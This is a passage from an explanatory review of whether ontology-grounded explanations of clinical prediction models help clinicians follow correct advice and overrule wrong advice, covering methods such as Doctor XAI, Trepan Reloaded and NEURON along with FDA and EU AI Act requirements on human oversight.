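# Ontology-grounded explanations and clinicians' calibrated reliance on predictive models: the evidence and how to test it

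## The question and the terms it uses

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's diagnosis or risk from their data. Its inputs typically come from the health record (age, past diagnoses, laboratory values, drugs, vital signs). Its output is short, such as a 31% risk of readmission within 30 days, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or an alert when the estimated risk of sepsis passes a threshold. The clinician then decides what to do and is free to disregard the output.

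Few clinicians could work out from such a number how the model arrived at it, so developers often add an explanation, a further display meant to account for the output. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output and often appears as a bar chart with, for instance, a raised creatinine at the top. Some developers provide an ontology-grounded explanation, which uses a domain ontology (here, a medical one) to select, structure or express its content. The clinician might then read "chronic kidney disease" and "type 2 diabetes" where a plain attribution would have listed forty separate codes and test results.

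Whether this helps is an open question. Clinicians might use the explanation to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, or they might just accept its advice more often because it now reads like something a colleague would write. Counting accepted recommendations cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right. Without the explanation, clinicians accept 70, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. They make 70 correct decisions, since they also overrule the other 10 wrong recommendations. With the explanation, they accept the same 70 and 15 more. Correct decisions rise to 85 if all 15 are right, but fall to 65 if 10 of the 15 are wrong.

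### What an ontology contains

A domain ontology is a formal, machine-readable account of a field's concepts and how they relate. A small branch of ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, looks like this:

- E10–E14 Diabetes mellitus
  - E11 Type 2 diabetes mellitus
    - E11.2 with renal complications
    - E11.3 with ophthalmic complications
    - E11.4 with neurological complications

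The code E11.2 has E11 as its parent, and E11.3 and E11.4 are among its siblings. If a model takes these three complication codes as separate inputs, software can use the links to move up one level and report their joint contribution as "type 2 diabetes". The clinician gets a shorter, more familiar explanation but loses the information about which complication mattered.

ICD contains codes for diseases, injuries and causes of death, and health systems use these codes for statistics and often for billing. SNOMED CT contains several hundred thousand clinical concepts, including findings, procedures, body structures and organisms, with formal relations between them. The Human Phenotype Ontology contains terms for patients' abnormal features, such as seizures or short stature, and links them to the diseases, mostly genetic, in which they occur.

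Their structures differ, which affects explanations. In ICD-10 each code has a single parent, so E11.2 (type 2 diabetes with kidney complications) sits under diabetes and not under kidney disease. SNOMED CT and the Human Phenotype Ontology allow several parents, so kidney disease due to diabetes can sit under both. Purists call ICD-10 a classification and reserve "ontology" for the other two. But explaining a model's output relies heavily on the parent-and-child structure, which ICD-10 also has.

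### Faithfulness and plausibility

Philosophers have not settled what makes a medical explanation good. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, review the philosophical literature and find disagreement even on whether explanations are worth demanding. They report Alex London's view that accuracy should come first, since medicine often succeeds by relying on validated associations without a robust causal model. Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, reply that accuracy alone cannot justify trust. Boge and Mosig want explanations that researchers can test and that connect to causal hypotheses. An experiment cannot settle the dispute where it concerns what clinicians are owed, but it can settle the narrower question of whether clinicians decide better when they see the explanation.

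Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a model that estimates the risk of death in pneumonia might rely heavily on the hour at which staff ordered a blood test, because tests ordered at three in the morning tend to be for very sick people. A faithful explanation would list the hour of the order first. An explanation that named heart failure and kidney disease instead would look more convincing to most physicians but would misdescribe the model. ICD has no code for the hour of a blood test, so an explanation restricted to ICD concepts would omit the one item that might have made a physician suspicious of the model.

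Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence. They also object to evaluations that treat user satisfaction or perceived plausibility as trust. The warning is quite relevant to ontology-grounded explanations, since familiar medical vocabulary is likely to make them seem more plausible whether or not it makes them more faithful.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

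Trust is a clinician's belief that the model is reliable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the model's advice, and researchers measure it by recording decisions. A person's trust and reliance can differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, and that someone else may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

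Reliance is calibrated when the clinician follows correct advice and overrules wrong advice. Many papers call this appropriate reliance. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both depend on two separate traits of the clinician's behaviour. Acceptance tendency is how readily the clinician follows advice, whether or not it is correct, and discrimination is how well the clinician tells correct advice from wrong advice.

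Clinicians can make better decisions without getting better at discriminating between right and wrong recommendations. In the earlier example, clinicians rejected 30 recommendations, of which 20 were right and 10 were wrong. Suppose they had instead tossed a coin for each of those 30 and accepted it on heads. On average, they would have accepted 10 more right recommendations and 5 more wrong ones, bringing acceptances to 85 and raising correct decisions from 70 to 75 with no improvement in their judgement. Because the model is right 80% of the time, anything that leads clinicians to accept more of its recommendations will tend to increase their correct decisions.

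A single measure of reliance can mislead. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice, which was right for some lesions and wrong for others. The advice improved their accuracy by only 1% on average. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the dermatologist kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The low switching rate suggests that the 86% reflects a general reluctance to change answers more than good judgement, because people who rarely change their answers will also reject most wrong advice. The study did find stronger reliance on correct than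 on incorrect advice, but the difference was very small (Cohen's *d* of 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation).

Studies of this kind with professionals seem scarce. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance from participants' behaviour and kept 22, of which 20 used novices. They searched Scopus and a computing library, and most of the studies they kept came from computing venues, so they may have missed some clinical work. They also excluded experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because these measures do not capture whether reliance was appropriate.

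"Calibration" has two other meanings in this field, and a paper can switch between meanings without marking the change. A model's probabilities are calibrated if about 20 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the event. A clinician's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the diagnoses they feel 80% sure of are correct. Neither guarantees calibrated reliance. A model that gives every patient on a ward the ward's average risk is well calibrated on that ward, but it can't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A clinician whose confidence is well calibrated may still never change a decision on any model's advice.

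Some papers also use "calibrated trust" or "appropriate trust" to mean that a user's belief about a system matches its actual performance. Such trust is useful, but it also falls short of calibrated reliance, because a clinician who correctly believes that a model is right 80% of the time still does not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses "automation bias" to mean people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Experiments can easily miss errors of omission if researchers record only how clinicians respond to alerts, because those records leave out patients for whom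 an alert should have fired but did not.

### Who wants the answer, and what regulators ask for

A developer has to decide whether mapping a model's inputs onto SNOMED CT is worth the work, and a hospital has to decide whether to turn on the resulting display. Clinicians also have a stake, because they are accountable if a persuasive display leads them to accept wrong advice. Küper and colleagues note that physicians must make the final decision for ethical and legal reasons, even when a system supports them. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have already written something like a requirement for explanation into their rules.

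The US version is part of the statutory definition of a medical device. The statute excludes decision-support software for health professionals from that definition if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails any criterion remains a device subject to FDA oversight, but it is not illegal. FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding and replaced a version from 6 January.

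FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. They should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values. FDA wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the intended user can understand independently, and it warns against information overload. It adds that showing clearly how the logic applied to the particular patient will help.

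An explanation in standard diagnostic terms seems to fit this description fairly well. But FDA's recommendations concern what the developer supplies. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their implementation meets the criterion, and it sets no figure for how often clinicians should catch a wrong recommendation.

In the guidance, FDA holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test, but it keeps the same software under oversight as a device if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. It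 similarly distinguishes an estimate of mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, which supports planning, from a prediction of in-hospital death that uses near real-time measurements and is meant to trigger immediate escalation.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, FDA moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but kept its overall approach. Covington adds that FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical. Someone planning a study of a sepsis alert should probably assume that decisions based on the alert do count.

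In the European Union, the relevant provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The clause on interpretation mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the article comes to requiring an explanation, and it doesn't specify what kind.

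Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely automatically on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. On its face, this is a duty about awareness, and the article sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how an authority could check compliance with such requirements, which is far from obvious. An experiment that measured discrimination directly would be one kind of evidence to offer.

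None of this applies yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law, a group that includes most medical-device software. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

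The rules for medical devices may change again before then. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices in the EU, explains in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. However, the amending law requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit individual requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection, and Article 14 is among the articles it may limit. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has since set out its position on that reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere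 Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. A progress report from the Council of the EU (2026) gives early 2027 as the Parliament's target for voting on its position, so a team designing a study now for the European market does not yet know the final wording it will have to satisfy.

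## How an ontology is built into an explanation

Developers can introduce an ontology at several points in the process that leads from a patient's record to an explanation, and the point they choose limits how faithful the explanation can be. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) sorts the uses of ontologies by purpose, such as describing the parts of an explainable system or adjusting how general an explanation is. Sorting them by point of entry is more useful for judging faithfulness. An ontology can guide the search for an explanation, shape a simpler model that stands in for the original, form part of the prediction model itself, or be applied only after a feature attribution exists.

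### Guiding the search for an explanation

Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) introduced Doctor XAI, a method for explaining one prediction about one patient. They applied it to Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from a list of past visits, each with its diagnosis codes from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. They explained the ten diagnosis groups, out of 272, that the network ranked highest.

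Doctor XAI treats the network as a black box, using only the network's inputs and outputs. It creates synthetic patients who resemble the real one, runs the network on each of them, and fits a decision tree to the results. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, but it only has to do so for patients like this one. The ontology helps choose and alter those patients.

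The method starts by measuring how similar two diagnoses are. A plain comparison of codes would treat two different fractures as no more alike than a fracture and food poisoning. Doctor XAI instead uses the Wu-Palmer score, which is high when two codes share an ancestor deep in the hierarchy:

WuP(a, b) = 2 × d(L, R) / (d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, R))

Here L is the lowest ancestor that codes a and b share, R is the root of the hierarchy, and d is the number of links between two points. For example, low blood sodium (276.1) and acidosis (276.2) share the parent 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. If 276 lies three links below the root, under a chapter and a block, and each code lies one link below 276, their similarity is 2 × 3 / (1 + 1 + 2 × 3) = 0.75. Low sodium and uncomplicated diabetes (250.0) share only the chapter, one link below the root, so their similarity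 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3 + 2 × 1) = 0.25. Low sodium and inflammation of the oesophagus (530.1) share only the root, so their similarity is 0.

Doctor XAI then measures the distance between two visits as the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code has a weight of 1 minus the similarity between the two codes, so swapping 276.1 for 276.2 has a weight of 0.25, while adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1. To compare whole patients, it uses dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences even if one runs faster than the other. Two patients with the same course of illness can therefore count as similar even if one visited the hospital more often. The method keeps the *k* most similar real patients, with *k* set to 10, 30 or 50 in the experiments.

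It next alters those neighbours to make synthetic patients. It doesn't alter the patient whose prediction needs explaining, because the network might give the same output for every variant of a single history, and a tree can learn nothing from identical outputs. Panigutti and colleagues illustrate the alteration with this history:

- Visit 1: 276.1, 276.2
- Visit 2: 276.4, 530.1
- Visit 3: 507, 530
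- Visit 4: 276.2, 530.19

The method picks a code at random, say 276.4 (mixed acid-base disorder), and masks every code in the history that begins with 276. Visit 1 is now empty, and only 530.1, 507, 530 and 530.19 remain in the others. The original history contains seven different codes, so masking them individually would allow 2⁷ = 128 variants. Many of these would remove one acid-base disorder but leave a closely related one. The network's output might then hardly change, even if it depended heavily on disorders of that kind. Grouping by prefix reduces the seven codes to three categories (276, 507 and 530) and the variants to 2³ = 8, with whole conditions removed together.

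Doctor AI then predicts each synthetic patient's next diagnoses, which serve as the labels for training the decision tree. Since a decision tree needs a fixed-length list of numbers and not a sequence of visits, the method sums a weight for each visit at which a code occurs. The weight is 0.5 for the last visit and halves with each earlier one. In the history above, 276.2 occurs at the first and last of four visits, so its value is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625.

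The explanation is the real patient's path through the finished tree, written as a rule. In one example, the patient had four visits, and part of the rule concerned code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure. The code occurred at the second-to-last visit, which gave it a value of 0.25. The tree's threshold was 0.12, so this part of the rule means that the patient had this kind of kidney failure at least once in the last three visits.

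Doctor XAI's rule names individual codes, not the broader categories used for masking. The ontology determined which synthetic patients the tree learned from, but a clinician reading the rule would see little sign of it. Doctor XAI therefore mostly changes how the explanation is found, which matters for anyone testing whether ontology vocabulary affects reliance. Masking related codes as a group also gives the tree fewer chances to learn which of them mattered, although the final rule may name just one.

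To measure faithfulness, Panigutti and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 intensive-care patients and calculated how well each tree reproduced the network's outputs on synthetic patients held back from training. They call this fidelity and score it from 0 to 1. With *k* at 10, mean fidelity was 0.89 for trees trained on synthetic neighbours with ontology-based masking and 0.77 for a version that did not use the ontology. A third version chose the neighbours with the ontology but altered them with ordinary random changes, and scored 0.73. The masking therefore seems to account for the gain, and choosing neighbours with the ontology did not help by itself. With *k* at 50, the advantage almost disappeared (0.79 with ontology-based masking, 0.78 without the ontology).

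The scores of 0.89 and 0.77 are hard to compare because each version seems to have been tested on its own synthetic patients, and the network may just be easier to imitate on masked histories than on randomly altered ones. Panigutti and colleagues also report how often the tree matches the network on the real patient, and every version trained on synthetic patients scores at least 0.98. But this measure counts agreement over all 272 diagnosis groups, so a tree that missed all ten of the network's diagnoses and agreed on the other 262 groups would still score 0.96.

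Fidelity also doesn't measure how accurate the network is, so a faithful explanation can still be a poor reason to follow a prediction. When Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on these data, its top ten predictions contained 35% of the diagnoses that the patient went on to receive. Listing the patient's ten most frequent past diagnoses found 38%.

### Favouring general concepts in a surrogate tree

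Doctor XAI fits a new tree for each patient, whereas Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, extracts a single tree that describes a neural network's behaviour across all cases. Trepan repeatedly splits the cases on the feature that best separates the network's two predicted classes. It also generates extra cases for the network to classify, so that the lower branches don't run short of data.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, modified Trepan to prefer features that correspond to general concepts, on the hypothesis that people understand these more easily. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, gives each feature an information content:

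IC = 1 − log(number of concepts at or below the feature's concept) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In a small example ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 of them and has an information content (IC) of about 0.03, while "loan applicant" covers 2 and has an IC of 0.73. These counts include some formal extras, such as an empty concept at the bottom. Standard Trepan scores a feature by its information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the network's output. Trepan Reloaded multiplies that gain by 1 − IC.

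The adjustment can outweigh a large difference in gain. If a specific feature has a gain of 0.30 and an information content of 0.73, and a general one has a gain of 0.10 and an information content of 0.03, their adjusted scores are 0.081 and 0.097. The tree therefore splits on the general feature, although it is only a third as informative about the network.

A feature with no counterpart in the ontology gets an adjusted score of 0 and cannot appear in the tree. This happened in loan approval, one of the two domains that Confalonieri and colleagues tested. Their ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so the tree omitted both. The tree also put gender near the top, because gender was a more general concept than being married or self-employed. Someone reading that tree could not tell whether the network used credit history. An ICD-based tree would also omit the hour of the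 blood test in the pneumonia example, for the same reason.

Using the ontology slightly reduced fidelity, the percentage of cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. For a neural network that predicted heart disease, fidelity fell from 89.25% with Trepan to 88.17% with Trepan Reloaded. For the loan network, it fell from 92.75% to 92.64%. The trees' accuracy against the true outcomes fell further, by 3.2 percentage points for heart disease and 1.6 for loans. However, volunteers used the ontology-based trees faster and more accurately.

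With a fidelity of 88%, the tree still contradicts the network in about 12 of every 100 cases, and the clinician can't tell which. More fundamentally, the tree and the network can agree on outputs while using different inputs. If blood pressure and age rise together, a tree that splits on age can reproduce much of what a network computes from blood pressure. The one-point figure is therefore weak evidence that the tree gives the network's actual reasons. It also comes from two small networks and two purpose-built ontologies of fewer than 30 classes each, so it might not hold for a model with thousands of codes.

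### Predicting the concepts before the diagnosis

Doctor XAI and Trepan Reloaded are post hoc, meaning they explain a finished model. Developers can avoid needing a surrogate by building the concepts into the model, so that it predicts the concepts first and derives the diagnosis from them. Researchers often call this design a concept bottleneck.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) uses an ontology to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles). The ontology lists ten criteria for melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and eight for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. It has much less structure than SNOMED CT. Fourteen dermatologists applied it to 3,611 magnified images of skin lesions, selecting the criteria present in each image and outlining where they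 saw them.

The classifier estimates whether each criterion is present in an image. A fixed rule then gives the diagnosis, which is melanoma if the classifier detects at least two melanoma criteria and nevus otherwise. Chanda and colleagues chose the threshold of two because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms, and it resembles a checklist that dermatologists already use.

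They also trained the classifier to find each criterion in the right place. They used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of an image that most influenced an output, and penalized the classifier when its map overlapped poorly with the dermatologists' outlines. This penalty had ten times the weight of the penalty for predicting the wrong criteria.

The clinician sees the diagnosis, the criteria in words and an outline of the most influential regions. The display reads "strong evidence of" a criterion if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7, and "some evidence of" it otherwise. Chanda and colleagues first calibrated the confidence values, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

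Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and nevi that the classifier gets right, was 81%, against 80% for a conventional classifier. Models that were interpretable by design were uncommon when Chanda and colleagues built theirs. The journal version of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* (2024) cites a review of 29 studies that explained AI on images of this kind, only two of which used such models. Chanda and colleagues later tested their system with 116 clinicians, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists.

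Under the stated rule, the classifier diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma criteria and nevus otherwise. The criteria given for a melanoma diagnosis are therefore faithful to the last step by construction. The nevus criteria play no part in the diagnosis, so a clinician who reads that a lesion is a nevus because it has a single pattern and colour is given features that the classifier detected but did not use to reach its diagnosis.

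The earlier step, from the image to the criteria, remains a black box. The classifier could output "grey patterns" because of grey patterns or because of something else that tends to accompany them. Two results from Chanda and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. In their classifier, the average Grad-CAM influence inside the lesion was 36 times that of the surrounding skin, compared with 4 times in the conventional classifier. When they pasted images of rulers onto the photographs (dermatologists often place a ruler beside a suspicious lesion), their classifier's outputs changed less than the conventional one's.

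The labels are a more serious concern. The dermatologists already knew the true diagnosis when they selected criteria to justify it, and someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may be more likely to see grey in it. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to report "grey patterns" partly when a lesion looks malignant for other reasons. The criterion would then be weaker independent evidence for the diagnosis than it appears.

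One of the nevus criteria, "melanoma simulator", seems to mean a nevus that resembles a melanoma, so it describes no particular visible feature. One dermatologist selected it for most of the nevus images. Because Chanda and colleagues combined the labels of everyone who annotated an image, this dermatologist's selections were enough to make it the classifier's most common explanation for a nevus. Many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with that explanation.

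### Adding concepts and text to a finished attribution

Most hospitals can't redesign the models they buy, but they can change the display. The easiest way to add an ontology is therefore to leave the model unchanged, compute a standard feature attribution, and use the ontology to translate or supplement the result. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, takes the difference between the model's output for a patient and a baseline output, and divides it among the inputs according to each one's average effect when added to different combinations of the others.

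Because SHAP contributions add up, software can total them under a shared parent. Suppose a mortality model assigns +0.10 to type 2 diabetes with kidney complications and −0.07 to type 2 diabetes with eye complications, perhaps because patients with a recorded eye complication get regular check-ups. The total under "type 2 diabetes" is +0.03. This small total hides two strong, opposite contributions, and a chart of the ten largest contributions might leave it out.

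Grouping diagnosis codes makes explanations easier to read. *xMICD* (2026) compares several ways of representing diagnoses in a prediction model. Explanations based on raw ICD codes were fragmented, whereas codes grouped into clinical categories, such as respiratory disorders and infections, gave a clearer overview. Another option, an embedding, turns each code into a list of numbers so that related codes have similar lists. Embeddings can capture useful statistical relationships, but a clinician can't interpret a contribution from, say, the seventeenth number in a list. *xMICD* addresses this by replacing those numbers with the patient's similarity to each of a set of named disease groups.

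An explanation can't include information that the record doesn't reliably contain. In the same comparison, when the model used raw codes, the code for a do-not-resuscitate order was not among the most influential predictors, probably because the code is rare or staff record it inconsistently. The explanation was faithful to the model in leaving the code out, but a clinician could easily take its absence to mean that the order had been considered and found unimportant.

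Developers can also add text from outside the model to an explanation. Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, did this for a model that estimates whether a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. Its inputs are grouped diagnosis codes, age group and sex. A post hoc method identified the most important inputs, and language models then searched the American Diabetes Association's guidelines for passages that answered clinicians' likely questions about the patient, the prediction and those inputs. A dashboard combined the risk, the important inputs and the guideline passages. Four medical experts reviewed it for 20 typical patients.

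Chari and colleagues deliberately took the added context from sources that the prediction model had not used. That may well make the context useful, but it can't make the explanation more faithful to the model. For instance, they expect clinicians to ask what the patient's A1C (a measure of average blood sugar) was at the time of the prediction. The model's inputs include no laboratory values, so the answer describes the patient but isn't part of the reason for the estimate. Their earlier paper, *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (2021), lists whether each answer came from the algorithm or from the guidelines. Showing these labels on the screen would be a simple safeguard.

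*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) takes this further and has a language model write the whole explanation. It predicts deaths in hospital among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. The prediction model's inputs include 18 measurements and treatments, such as age, urine output and heart rate. They also include counts of the patient's SNOMED CT concepts in broad categories, and an embedding that condenses all of those concepts into 32 numbers. The ontology is therefore used in both the prediction model's inputs and the explanation.

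The added inputs seem to improve the predictions considerably. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested four types of model and measured AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. AUC rose from 0.74–0.77 to 0.84–0.88 with the added inputs. But 38% of patients appeared in both the training and test data, and separating them lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.06. Panigutti and colleagues note that in an older dataset from the same hospital, staff assigned diagnosis codes at the end of the stay. If NEURON's concepts derive from such codes, part of the gain comes from information that nobody would have when making a real prediction.

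To produce the explanation, software ranks the inputs by their SHAP contributions and notes whether each raised or lowered the risk. It passes this to the language model along with the patient's values, relevant SNOMED CT concepts, a hand-written table of clinical thresholds and extracts from the patient's notes. The language model returns a section on each source and a closing summary. It is instructed not to mention SHAP. The 32 embedding numbers have no clinical meaning, so the software merges them into a single item, and any contribution they make to the prediction is not explained clinically.

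In the published example, the summary links high blood urea and low oxygen saturation to organ dysfunction. It then mentions vomiting blood and an underlying carcinoma. Neither is among the 18 basic inputs, and the clinician cannot tell from the summary whether either affected the predicted risk.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that, on average, the narratives mentioned inputs that accounted for 76% of the weight of the top SHAP contributions. The narratives gave an input's name, value and direction of effect all correctly for 61% of the items they should have covered. Despite strict instructions, the language model sometimes added information that was not in its sources. A smaller model occasionally wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the circulation, when the data showed they were not.

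A second language model then rated the explanations for faithfulness, giving the narratives 0.87 out of 1 and a plain-text version of the SHAP results 0.51. Yet the narratives took their account of the prediction from those same SHAP results, with about a quarter of the weight missing and other material added. They therefore seem unlikely to be more faithful to the prediction model than the SHAP results were. The rating probably reflects plausibility, which good prose improves. No clinicians took part in this evaluation, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with them.

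The narratives could also hide instability in the attribution from clinicians. When the researchers repeated the SHAP calculation for the same patient, the results had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical. Small changes to the patient's data also greatly altered the list of top SHAP features. Yet repeated narratives mentioned almost exactly the same factors each time (0.999).

### Characteristic faults

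All these methods depend on correct coding and, where records use more than one coding system, on a correct translation between them. Such translations are rarely exact. Chari and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2017, during which US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, so they had to define chronic kidney disease in both. Their ICD-9 list includes 403, kidney disease due to high blood pressure, but their ICD-10 list omits its counterpart, I12. The gap is probably harmless because coders using I12 are supposed to add a code that is on the list. If a coder forgets, the definition misses a case that it would have counted before the switch.

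An unmapped concept can also look like the absence of a condition. NEURON assigns zeros to patients without any SNOMED CT features, just as it would if they did not have the conditions. Doctor XAI relies on ICD-9, which, like ICD-10, gives each code a single parent, so masking everything under diabetes (250) can leave the resulting kidney disease in the history under 585. The network may then recover much of the information that the masking was meant to remove, in which case the decision tree will understate how much diabetes matters.

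| Where the ontology enters | Example | What the explanation can faithfully reflect | Characteristic faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the explanation | Doctor XAI (Panigutti and colleagues) | The model's outputs for similar patients, as far as the tree reproduces them | Related codes under another parent escape masking; the rule may name one code when the whole group mattered |
| Surrogate tree | Trepan Reloaded (Confalonieri and colleagues) | The model's outputs in most cases, but not necessarily the inputs behind them | Inputs missing from the ontology can't appear; over-general concepts displace more informative ones |
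| Prediction model itself | Melanoma classifier (Chanda and colleagues) | The step from melanoma criteria to diagnosis | Concept labels reflect the annotators' habits or their knowledge of the answer; catch-all concepts explain little |
| Finished attribution, grouped by concept | Diagnosis codes in clinical categories (*xMICD*) | The total contribution of each group | A wrong mapping credits the wrong disease; an over-general parent hides opposite effects |
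| Finished attribution, with added text | Diabetes dashboard (Chari and colleagues); NEURON (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Whatever part of the attribution survives in the text | A fluent narrative becomes detached from the model; facts about the patient pass for reasons; the language model invents details |

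## Why such explanations might improve reliance or only raise acceptance

An ontology-grounded explanation could change a clinician's decisions through verification or persuasion. Verification would improve discrimination, because the clinician checks the explanation's concepts against medical knowledge and the patient, and overrules the model after noticing reasoning that doesn't fit. In persuasion, the clinician takes familiar medical language as a sign of competence and accepts the output whether it is right or wrong, which would only raise acceptance tendency.

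Most of the experiments behind these accounts used lay people who solved mazes, priced cars or chose meals. They can show whether a psychological step occurs, but they provide little evidence about how much medical training changes it.

### Catching the error

Clinicians can use an explanation to catch a model's error only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, the error shows up in the explanation's concepts, and they know enough to recognize it. Checking the explanation must also take less effort than working out the case from scratch.

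*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. For example, if an AI system claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced the gain without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

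Few clinical predictions can be checked as directly as a path through a maze. A clinician can't verify a 31% risk of readmission at the bedside, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance. They can check only the reasons. Fok and Weld also claim that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. This seems right when an explanation points to evidence that settles the answer. A dermatologist told to look for grey patterns can see whether they are there, even if the classifier relied on something else. But when a clinician can check only the reasons, checking them helps little if the model didn't use them.

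A model's advice can also be right when its reasons look odd. Suppose a model gives a young woman with chest pain a high risk of a blood clot in the lung, and acne contributes most to the prediction. Doctors sometimes treat acne with contraceptive pills that raise the risk of clots, so acne may be a stand-in for a real cause, but a physician might dismiss the prediction as nonsense. Fok and Weld call this problem "right for the wrong reason" and note that even a clinician who doesn't dismiss the advice still has to solve the case from scratch.

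Fok and Weld also draw on psychological research into when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct solution. The group needs a shared vocabulary and enough information to solve the problem. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An ontology supplies the shared vocabulary, but it can't supply information missing from the record or a clinician's knowledge of a rare disease.

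### What checking costs

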